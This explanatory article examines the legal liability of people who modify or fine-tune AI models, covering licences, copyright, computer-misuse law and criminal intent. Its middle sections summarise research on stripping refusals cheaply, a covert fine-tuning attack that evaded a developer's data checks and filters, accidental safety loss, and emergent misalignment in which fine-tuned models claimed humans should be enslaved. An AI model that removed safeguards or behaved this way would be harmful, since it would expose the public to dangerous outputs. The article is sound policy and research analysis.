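# Legal liability of individuals who modify or fine-tune AI models without authorisation

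## What it means to modify an AI model without authorisation

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or a picture. The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so only a few companies and research groups can train them. Changing a finished model costs far less, and many people do it, including private individuals with a downloaded copy and rented computing power. The original developer is the company or group that trained a model, and a modifier is a person who changes a model that someone else trained. Liability for modification covers the lawsuits, regulatory demands and prosecutions that a modifier may face.

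Much of the relevant law predates AI models. Contract, copyright, computer-misuse and product-safety rules all affect people who modify models, and legislatures have begun to add AI-specific rules. How these rules interact remains unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research for policymakers, describes it as unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies a freely downloadable model for harmful purposes.

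### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it without asking anybody.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks AI models by how much access their developers give to outsiders. Google's Flamingo is at the lowest level, because outsiders cannot use it at all. Customers can use Midjourney's image model only through a particular application, while programmers can send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 from their own software. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its service. All of these models are closed, because the developer keeps the weights. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models can still come with conditions. Meta releases its Llama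 models under a restrictive licence and does not share the training code, so most specialists do not regard them as "open source".

Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (general models that others adapt to particular tasks) in 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best of them trail the leading closed models by only several months. A release can't be undone, because taking a model off a hosting website stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies on private disks.

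*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) ranks ways of adapting a model by depth. The shallowest is the prompt, the text that a user types in. A prompt changes the input but not the model's weights, so if someone gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot with a cleverly worded request, the model is still the same for the next user. Adjusting a setting such as "temperature", which governs how random the outputs are, or connecting the model to a folder of documents also leaves the weights unchanged.

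Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. It either changes the model's weights directly or trains a small add-on to them, as the popular technique of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does. This produces a file that changes the model's behaviour for everyone who runs it, and that its maker can copy, post or sell. Most of the legal difficulty starts from that file, since a prompt leaves nothing comparable behind. Some techniques are harder to classify. In distillation, for instance, someone trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and so gains much of the larger model's ability without touching its weights.

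A developer can protect against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests, which builds the refusals into its weights, or by running filters around the model on its own servers. Downloading the model bypasses those filters, and fine-tuning can weaken the refusals. Some modifiers do this on purpose, but *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) stresses that it also happens by accident, citing an experiment in which harmless, commonly used training data weakened a model's safeguards. Closed models can lose their safeguards too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration that removed safeguards from both the open-weight Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

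### An invented hobbyist

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a woman who writes stories in her spare time wants a model that writes better fiction. She downloads an open-weight language model with 30 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on about eighty novels' worth of fiction, or 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The modified model writes better stories, but it also refuses fewer harmful requests. She uploads it to a public website, where strangers begin to download it for free.

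Some of those strangers may rely on her work without checking it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of safety loss in small fine-tuned models, describes organisations that may reuse other people's fine-tunes from public sites without repeating the original safety training. Although she means no harm and charges nothing, anyone who downloads her model also gets its weakened safeguards.

Much of the legal answer depends on what she knew about the lost refusals when she uploaded the model and what the original model's licence said, neither of which is known yet.

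### Unauthorised by whom?

The term "unauthorised" is ambiguous unless it is clear whose permission is missing. A person modifying a model may lack permission from any of at least three parties, and each party's permission is independent of the others'.

Authorisation can come from the rights holder. The original developer sets conditions on its model, through a licence if people download the weights and through terms of service if they use the model online. Breaking those conditions is first of all a private dispute between the developer and the modifier. The hobbyist would face such a dispute if, for example, the licence barred her from sharing modified versions. The novelists whose books she trained on may also hold rights, and the developer's licence cannot grant permission on their behalf.

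Another is the owner of a computer system, who is wronged when someone gets into a machine, or a part of it, that is off limits. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) summarises the main American statute as creating criminal and civil liability for anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to the information does not break this law merely by having an improper purpose. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal, in *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, that an offender has to bypass "a gate that is down". The Court did not decide whether a contract term can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can. The digital-rights group EFF reads most of the opinion as pointing towards technical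 barriers. On either reading the hobbyist is safe under this statute, because she trained a downloaded model on a machine that she owned or rented.

As far as the state is concerned, conduct is lawful unless a statute forbids it or requires a permit for it, and a developer's licence cannot lift a statutory ban. A stark example is the making of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making it.

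One act can therefore be permitted in one sense and forbidden in another, as some simplified cases show:

| Act | Rights holder | System owner | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist fine-tunes and shares a downloaded model under a licence that allows both | Permits | Permits | Permits, unless a specific rule applies |
| A modifier sells a fine-tuned model although the licence bars commercial use | Forbids | Permits | Mostly leaves it to a civil claim |
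| A customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, on data that the terms of service ban | Forbids | Open to argument | Depends on the data and the purpose |
| An intruder copies a closed model's weights from the developer's servers and retrains them | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids the intrusion |
| A modifier adapts a downloaded image model, under a licence without limits on use, and makes child sexual abuse images with it | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

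If a legislature confused these senses and criminalised "unauthorised modification", meaning modification without the rights holder's permission, each company could write part of the criminal law through its own licence and change it with the next release. The statute would also not cover the person in the last row, who broke no licence.

### Civil claims, regulatory duties and crimes

A modifier who does wrong in one of these ways may face three kinds of proceeding. In a civil case, a private party sues for compensation or a court order to stop the conduct. The claimant normally bears the burden of proof, and in England and the United States must show that the claim is more likely true than not. These cases usually involve harm without bad intent. Hacker and Holweg imagine a fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because the training data happened to contain several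 news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. The modifier intended no harm, but the professor has still suffered an injury and will seek compensation.

Regulatory duties are obligations to a public authority, such as testing a model or documenting how somebody changed it. A regulator can enforce them even if nobody has been harmed. The EU's AI Act places most such duties on the "provider", the person who develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a modifier can become one. Hacker and Holweg warn against assuming that this settles who owes compensation, because whether a modifier is a provider under the AI Act is a separate question from whether they are the "manufacturer" of a defective product under EU product liability law. They argue that courts should read both sets of rules as applying the same test, which is whether the person made a "substantial modification"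 (a change large enough to make the modifier responsible for a new product or system). No court has yet had to adopt this reading.

Criminal liability is the gravest of the three, since the state can imprison people. The prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. As Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains, it must generally prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea* or the mental element. The levels of that element form a ladder, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening Facebook messages, contains convenient definitions. The hobbyist could stand on any rung, with the same file on the same website:

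- **Purpose.** A person consciously desires the result. The hobbyist would have chosen her training text in order to strip out the refusals, with the stories as a pretext.
- **Knowledge.** A person is aware that the result is practically certain. She wanted only better prose, but she tested the model, saw that it now answered dangerous questions, and uploaded it anyway.
- **Recklessness.** A person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She had read that fine-tuning often weakens safeguards, suspected that hers had, and preferred not to look.
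- **Negligence.** A person is unaware of a substantial risk but should be aware of it. The thought never crossed her mind, although it would have occurred to a reasonable person in her place.

Strict liability is a lower standard than negligence because it requires no proof of fault. It is common in product liability and minor regulatory offences but rare in serious crime.

A statute that requires knowledge has to specify what the prosecution must prove the defendant knew, because a modifier may know that a model refuses less without knowing that anyone will use it to hurt somebody. According to Just Security, most ordinary American criminal statutes require that defendants act "knowingly", meaning that they were aware of the facts, whether or not they realised that the conduct was illegal. Some statutes, including those on copyright and export controls, may require that they act "willfully",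 knowing that the law forbids the act. The difference could be decisive for a hobbyist without a lawyer. Liability for helping with someone else's crime usually requires even more, namely an intentional step to further that crime with the aim that it succeed, so putting a file where a criminal might find it falls well short.

The hobbyist's motive, her love of fiction, is no defence if she knew what the statute required her to know, though it may persuade a prosecutor not to charge her or a judge to be lenient.

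Deciding what mental state the law should require involves a trade-off. The justices in *Counterman* accepted that requiring proof of a mental state lets some dangerous people escape liability, because the state cannot always prove what they were thinking. But it also means that people need not avoid lawful conduct for fear of a mistake, an accusation or a legal bill. The majority required recklessness for threats. Its reasoning rests on the constitutional protection of speech, so a court might not treat the publication of model weights in the same way. The same concern still applies to models, because a careful hobbyist might sensibly stop sharing them altogether if she could be taken to court over any loss of refusals.

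### Which act, and by what route

A lawmaker could target any of several acts in the hobbyist's story. She downloaded a model, trained it, perhaps neglected to test it, and published it, and other people then used it in ways she did not control. A rule against unauthorised training would apply to her even if the file never left her computer. A rule against publication would not cover private experiments. A rule triggered by harm would exempt most modifiers, but it would apply only after someone had been harmed.

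Williams and colleagues, writing about the EU and the UK, set out three options for policymakers: place duties directly on modifiers, require original developers to make harmful modification harder, or pass no new rules and instead clarify how existing civil law applies and issue voluntary guidance. They expect that duties on original developers will be necessary, and would keep duties on modifiers in reserve for those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. None of the options is a new criminal offence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* does include criminal liability for "foreseeable harms" among its responses to large-scale misuse, along with civil liability, technical controls and international standards.

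The evidence of harm is uneven. In March 2025 Williams and colleagues found that verifiable cases of concrete damage by modifiers were "surprisingly scarce", possibly because injuries are hard to trace to a particular modification. The finding on child abuse images came eight months later and concerns people who, unlike the hobbyist, adapt models for a purpose that is already criminal. Which of the hobbyist's acts, if any, should the law cover, and should it do so through the developer's licence, a regulator, a claim by an injured person or a prosecution?

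## What modification costs and how it changes a model

A fine-tune like the hobbyist's costs very little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 305 million tokens in about 17 hours, using two data-centre chips. The hobbyist's model has about four times as many parameters, but her text is one-thirtieth as long. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to both, so she would need about five hours on one such chip. These chips rent for a few dollars an hour, so her bill would probably stay under $50.

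The effects of modifying a model are harder to predict than the cost. A modifier can remove a model's safeguards on purpose, weaken them by accident or make the model more capable, sometimes in the same training run.

### Removing safeguards on purpose

Removing a model's refusals can cost even less than teaching it to write fiction. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, as few as ten purpose-written examples were enough in the 2023 demonstration by Qi and colleagues on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, mentioned earlier, and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service charged less than $0.20. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes could still defeat current protections against tampering.

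Williams and colleagues cite experiments, one of them on a Llama 2 model, in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training and kept most of the models' abilities. They also describe a covert attack on GPT-4, a closed model. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make it act on harmful instructions, and evaded both the inspection of their training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

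Some methods involve no training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes altering a model directly so that it loses the ability to refuse requests, which tends to be cheaper than fine-tuning. A law that defined modification as "further training", or measured it by training compute, would not cover this method.

Until recently, a person still needed to know how models work inside to modify them this way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of public hosting sites by 10a Labs, reports that this changed in November 2025, when people began to use a new automated tool. Modifiers published about 89 newly stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The tool produced only a little over half of the new models, so output from other methods must have grown too. Still, a lack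 of money or skill no longer prevents people from doing this.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Qi and colleagues also ran the experiment on accidental loss of safety that Williams and colleagues cite. Models fine-tuned on a standard collection of instructions and answers complied with more harmful requests than before. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for testing and repairing such losses, reports that other researchers have since found the same effect across families of open-weight models, including with small LoRA add-ons. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Screening the training data does little to prevent this, because screening tools look for toxic content and these examples contain none.

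The amount of safety a model loses through fine-tuning varies. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports an experiment on guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. The increase was 13 percentage points on one set of test prompts and 3.2 points on another.

Some attacks also worked on the original model, and on these averages more than half of the successes after fine-tuning might have happened anyway. Someone who blames a modifier for a particular harmful answer would have to address the possibility that the original model would have given it too.

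The variation between tests also makes it hard for a careful modifier to know whether she has made a model less safe. *SafeTune* cites an audit of publicly released models whose results differed between tests even within one model family, and concludes that a single safety test is an unreliable guide. The hobbyist could run one test, see no change, and upload a weakened model in good faith, which will matter under any rule that depends on what she knew. However, Williams and colleagues observe that a modifier who holds the weights, as the hobbyist does, may be better equipped to find a problem than a customer who fine-tunes a closed model from outside, and that original developers cannot predict every change others will make.

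However, training a model on harmless data does not prove that a person meant no harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that attackers can undo some safeguards exceptionally cheaply with ordinary text, because they need not collect dangerous material. Two people could therefore train on the same text and get the same weakened model, one accidentally and the other deliberately.

Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects beyond the loss of refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models solely to write computer code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on matters unrelated to code, and some produced claims that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of safeguards because the model produces harmful content unprompted, rather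 than only when a user asks for it.

The training data in that experiment was flawed in only one respect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on an earlier report by the same team, notes that emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open-weight programming model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material. This evidence suggests the hobbyist has less reason to fear emergent misalignment than a loss of refusals, although neither comparison involved fiction.

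A modifier has more reason to worry if she trains on text that another model wrote, as many modifiers do. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misbehave by training it on insecure code, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. This could make the second model misbehave too, even though a modifier could read every line of such a dataset and find nothing wrong.

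### Gains in capability

Williams and colleagues also report the best-known attempt to measure how much a modifier can improve a model, by Davidson and colleagues in 2023. It measures the compute-equivalent gain. If a model improved after its original training scores as well on a test as an unimproved model trained with *k* times as much computing, the gain is *k*. Most of the techniques studied had a gain of more than 5, and many exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. On those figures, a modifier could spend under $100,000 on a model that cost $10 million to train, and might reach a score that would otherwise have taken five times the original computing.

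The result needs some care because several of the techniques leave the model's weights unchanged. These include better prompts, programs that let a model work through a task in stages, and methods for choosing the best of several answers. The gain is also specific to a test, so a large gain in one subject may not carry over to another. The figures are also three years old. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which fine-tuning on a few examples, together with longer reasoning, took a model significantly beyond its advertised abilities. According to the paper, researchers do not understand these untapped abilities well in open-weight models.

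Researchers disagree about what such gains consist of. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the start of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, hold that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" around them. If that is right, a cheap fine-tune mostly brings out what the original developer's training had already put there, and lawmakers could judge the danger better from the power of the original model than from the size of the change. Williams and colleagues similarly think that modifying a highly capable model is more likely to create an unacceptable risk, but they accept that someone could in theory improve a weaker model enough to create one.

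The wrapper view fits a case like the hobbyist's, in which a model that can already write learns a different style. It fits less well when a modifier wants to teach a model facts it has never seen, which the work on tamper resistance below suggests is much harder.

### How many modified models are in circulation

People routinely modify AI models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted about two million of them by 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads there to fine-tuned models. Most of these models have nothing to do with removing safeguards.

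In the newest count, which covers January 2024 to March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It also found 8,164 compressed copies that other users had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. Together these make up well under 1% of the models on the site. The figures are counts of pages on the website, so the same weights can appear more than once. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-5, to sort the models, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement.

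Older counts vary with what they include. 10a Labs cites a 2025 count by Sokhansanj, which covered 8,608 models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so even models described as "uncensored" refuse some. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 models without safeguards and confirmed all 84 in a random sample, but their total includes models that never had safeguards to remove.

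That affects the download figures in particular. Lin and colleagues report that people had downloaded 25 of these models more than a million times each, and one of them more than 19 million times. But that last one is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its original developer released without safeguards, so there were none for a modifier to remove. 10a Labs gives no download totals, so neither study shows how often people download models that a modifier has made less safe.

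10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that published stripped models, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but copies made from them remain elsewhere.

### Making models harder to tamper with

Original developers could reduce the problem by releasing models that resist modification. Most attempts add a defence after the main training, for example by disrupting how the model processes dangerous topics. The results have been poor. Casper and colleagues report that in tests by outside teams, the best defences withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

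O'Brien and colleagues intervened earlier, by filtering the training text to remove documents on aspects of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They then trained several models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge, even after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a defence of the older type. This may be the more important result for people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

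The experiment used small models that were not competitive with others of their size, and tested them with questions about fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. It did not measure whether a person could do more harm with one model than with another.

Filtering can also fail, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt. Adding a defence of the older type helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues say that such an attacker may gain little, because anyone who can find the text can also read it.

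A more basic limit of filtering is that it removes knowledge but does much less to change behaviour. Models trained without toxic text do not reliably become better at refusing, and some are easier to trick. Filtering would not have stopped the hobbyist's model from losing its refusals, but it would have reduced the dangerous knowledge the model could reveal once it stopped refusing. Results are mixed even for removing knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and they doubt how well it can work in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

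It is unclear whether these obstacles would stop a determined person. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and place more hope in the cost of good training data. The biology dataset they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost its makers over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands. This is a plausible obstacle for an individual, but only until somebody shares such a dataset. Casper and colleagues treat the effectiveness of such obstacles as an open question. Their assessment is not favourable to the O'Brien paper, but it is not independent either, because the two papers share their lead authors.

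Their review lists sixteen unsolved problems, several of which affect what the law can reasonably require of original developers. Researchers do not know whether later training can ever remove knowledge from a model deeply enough. They have no agreed way to test a model's resistance to tampering. Existing tests concentrate on fine-tuning, but merging two models or compressing one can also weaken safeguards. Hosting sites have no practical way to check thousands of uploads.

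Developers publish little about how their models respond to hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what hostile fine-tuning could do, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist it. Developers may do more than they report, but a rule requiring "state-of-the-art" tamper resistance would oblige them to do something that nobody currently knows how to do.

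### Evidence of actual harm

In March 2025, Williams and colleagues wrote that verified cases of harm were scarce across modified models of every type. The evidence since then looks quite different for images than for text.

For image models the harm is well established. Casper and colleagues agree with the *International AI Safety Report* that modified models are used to make child sexual abuse images. Part of their evidence is a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. That report predates the finding of scarcity. The disagreement may be about the standard of proof, because Williams and colleagues were looking for concrete harm with a demonstrable link to a modification. They knew of many fake sexual images of real people, for example, but not whether the makers had used modified models. With abuse images the link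 to harm is more direct, because the picture itself is illegal and does harm without anyone having to act on it.

A text model normally does harm only if somebody uses its output. The evidence here concerns the supply of models without safeguards and criminals' interest in them. Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI applications on the web and found that 52 ran on such models. These applications offered erotic role-play, some of it involving children, as well as uncensored chat and help with hacking and malicious code. One service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings related to models without safeguards, and experienced users teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

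10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a software-sharing site, that use or recommend stripped models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Here too, an AI model classified the applications without human checks, and an application on GitHub may have no users.

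These numbers make it hard to dismiss the risk from text models as hypothetical, but they measure services, software and advertisements rather than victims. They also don't show what would have happened without the modifications. Some of the services run on models that never had safeguards, and criminals can sometimes trick an unmodified model into helping them. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

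The timing in 10a Labs' data suggests that one more model stripped of its safeguards may add little. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise accelerated months before the automated tool multiplied the supply of models, and it coincided with easier ways of installing them. Application builders seem to want a model that is convenient to run, and a single model family accounts for 30% of the applications.

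The builders also often do not modify the models themselves. 10a Labs describes a GitHub user who offered a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both based on a stripped model that someone else had published long before. He supplied the malicious instructions and the interface but did not change the weights.

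## Breaking the developer's terms: licences, copyright and access to closed models

The original developer's legal options against an unwelcome modification depend on how the modifier obtained the model. If the modifier downloaded the weights, as the hobbyist did, the developer can rely on the licence and perhaps copyright. If the modifier got into a closed model without permission, the developer can also use the laws on hacking, bypassing digital locks and trade secrets, several of which carry prison sentences. Breaching a licence normally leads only to a civil claim, which the developer may find hard to win.

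### What the licences demand

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets anyone copy, modify and pass on the model free of charge, and the modifier owns the changes. People who share a modified version must include a copy of the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". They must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, a separate list of forbidden uses. Meta says developers may fine-tune Llama for languages it does not officially support, as long as they comply with both documents.

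If the hobbyist's model came with this licence, she could train it on novels and share the result, but she would break the terms by calling it "Storyteller" instead of "Llama Storyteller". It is less clear whether she would break them by accidentally weakening the model's refusals. Meta's use policy for an earlier model, Llama 3.2, forbids intentionally removing safety measures, which would not cover weakening them without noticing.

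Other licences are stricter about uses, or hardly restrict anything:

| Licence | Main limits on a modifier | Duties towards later recipients | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Community License | Use policy, naming and attribution rules | Enclose the agreement | Meta may end it for any breach, and it ends automatically if the user sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property |
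| CreativeML Open RAIL-M (early Stable Diffusion image models) | A list of banned uses, including medical advice | Impose the same bans on recipients | No general right to cancel, but the developer may restrict use that breaks the terms |
| MIT licence (DeepSeek's R1) | None on use | Keep the copyright notice | No termination clause |

Some licences also restrict the use of a model to build rivals. Meta barred people from using Llama 2 to improve any other language model, but dropped that ban in July 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) confirms the change with a line-by-line comparison. Meta now only requires people who distribute a model trained with Llama's outputs to include "Llama" in its name.

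For an individual, the most worrying clause in the Llama 4 licence is the indemnity, which requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim arising from their use or distribution of the model. If somebody sued Meta over harm done with the hobbyist's version, Meta could try to recover its costs from her.

### Whether the modifier agreed to anything

A developer suing for breach of a licence has to show that the modifier entered into a contract. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) examines each step of such a claim in American law, and this is one of the easier ones. Most American courts hold people to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice. People who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official source have to click to accept the licence.

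However, contracts bind only the people who enter into them. People who modify models often re-upload them with the licence changed or missing, and in 2024 people could use Stable Diffusion through another company's page that displayed no terms. The Llama 4 licence treats any use of the model as acceptance, but a court is unlikely to hold someone to terms they had no chance to see. If the hobbyist clicked "I Accept" and then uploaded her version without the licence, she broke her contract with Meta, but strangers who download it from her may have no contract with Meta.

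Copyright would close this gap, because it binds everyone whether or not they agreed to anything.

### Conditions and promises

Copyright reserves certain acts to the owner of a work, including copying, adapting and distributing it. A licence gives other people permission to do those things. If the permission depends on a condition and the user ignores it, the user has no permission and infringes copyright. If the user only breaks a promise that came with the permission, the permission still stands and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

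Two American appeal decisions show the difference between licence conditions and promises. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for model railways, whose licence required anyone distributing a modified version to credit the source and identify the changes. The court treated these terms as conditions, so a company that ignored them could be liable for copyright infringement. It also accepted that an author who charges nothing can have an economic interest in such terms. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a company sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft for the user, which the game's terms forbade. The court held that the ban was only a promise, because a player who uses such a program does none of the acts copyright reserves to the owner.

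Under this test, the Llama 4 requirements to include the agreement and credit Meta could be conditions, since they govern how people distribute the model. A ban on using the model to harass someone looks more like a promise. A ban on removing safeguards could be either, because copyright reserves the right to make altered versions to the owner.

The licence's wording also matters. The licence in *Jacobsen* allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms. The Llama 4 licence gives permission in one clause and lists the user's duties in others, so a modifier has some room to argue that the duties are promises rather than conditions.

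### Whether anyone owns the weights

All of this assumes that copyright exists in the weights, and Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not. US copyright law protects only what a human has authored. The US Copyright Office refuses to register a picture that an AI model made from a prompt alone, because it considers the prompt similar to instructions given to a commissioned artist, with the model determining how they are carried out. Henderson and Lemley reason that training is similar, because the developer chooses the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights.

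They also argue that weights are functional, amounting to a formula for turning inputs into outputs. The copyright statute excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation from protection.

Courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it, which could be a reason to protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer writes the original code and a compiler merely translates it, whereas nobody writes the weights in any form. Their distinction is reasonable but not conclusive, since a judge might give more credit to developers' choices about training.

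Developers could try to claim copyright in something other than the weights. They might argue that a model is a compilation of its training data, as an anthology is of its poems, but they rarely own that data, the United States has no separate right in databases, and gathering everything available on the internet involves little creative selection. A developer could also train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, then claim that every copy of the model contains a copy of the text. This argument would be awkward for companies that are defending themselves against similar claims by authors and newspapers. Copyright is more likely to protect the software that comes with a model, but users can usually run the weights with other software.

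Scholars whom Henderson and Lemley cite have raised similar doubts under EU and Canadian law. UK law may be more favourable to developers. When a computer generates a work without a human author, the UK's 1988 copyright statute treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. A developer would still have to persuade a court that a file of weights is the kind of work the statute covers.

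### Falling back on contract

A developer without copyright can still bring a breach of contract claim against anyone who accepted the licence. But contract law in the United States is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can block a claim even where the material has no copyright, because Congress left facts and ideas free to copy and a state should not let a company restrict that copying.

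Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a database and used it commercially, which the licence in the box forbade. A federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties and so isn't equivalent to copyright. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer's licence could well bind a modifier who clicked "I Accept", even if copyright doesn't protect the weights.

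The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim because it was in substance trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. A developer trying to control copies of weights it doesn't own would be in much the same position.

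In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, went further. X, the social media company, had sued a firm that collected public posts from its site. Alsup held that X's claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, and objected that X was imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of people rather than bargaining with an equal. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires all disputes to be heard in California courts. Other judges there do not have to follow Alsup, but a developer suing under the licence would have to address his reasoning.

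Henderson and Lemley expect that whether courts will enforce a term depends on its type. They consider bans on competition the least likely to be enforced, partly because developers who trained on the public's text without permission will struggle to justify forbidding others to train on theirs. Limits to non-commercial use are more likely to hold because they resemble demands for payment, which courts usually enforce. Terms against harmful uses may be more enforceable still, since a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy as well as control over copies. A ban on removing safeguards does not fit neatly into any of these groups, because it aims to protect the public but does so by restricting adaptation, which is a matter for copyright.

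A developer that gets this far still has to prove its loss. Meta gives Llama away, so an unsafe or wrongly named version doesn't cost it a sale. Henderson and Lemley say it is unclear what remedy a developer could get. A court could order the hobbyist to delete her model, but other people would keep their copies.

Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms could be enforceable, especially specific ones that have little to do with copying. They also see a drawback if other terms are unenforceable, because the First Amendment, which protects free speech, prevents American lawmakers from banning some hateful or false content that a company could ban in a contract. They still prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI are wrong, since a company will enforce the terms that suit its own interests.

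California has combined licence terms with statutory duties. Its AI Transparency Act requires covered companies to build hidden labels into the content their systems generate, and to require in their licences that users keep this labelling ability intact. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled it, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The duty to stop after this kind of modification comes from the statute, so the modifier could not escape it by showing that the licence was unenforceable.

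### What developers have done about modified models

By December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms against harmful use. They considered Stable Diffusion a perfect test case, because people were openly breaching its licence by using modified versions to make fake sexual images of real people. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of some of the websites involved, but under state law rather than the licence.

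The closest thing to enforcement against people who share weights came in March 2023, when Meta sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies of its first Llama model, including some on GitHub. Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices. The dispute was about copies of Meta's own model, so it did not settle what rights a developer has over somebody else's fine-tune.

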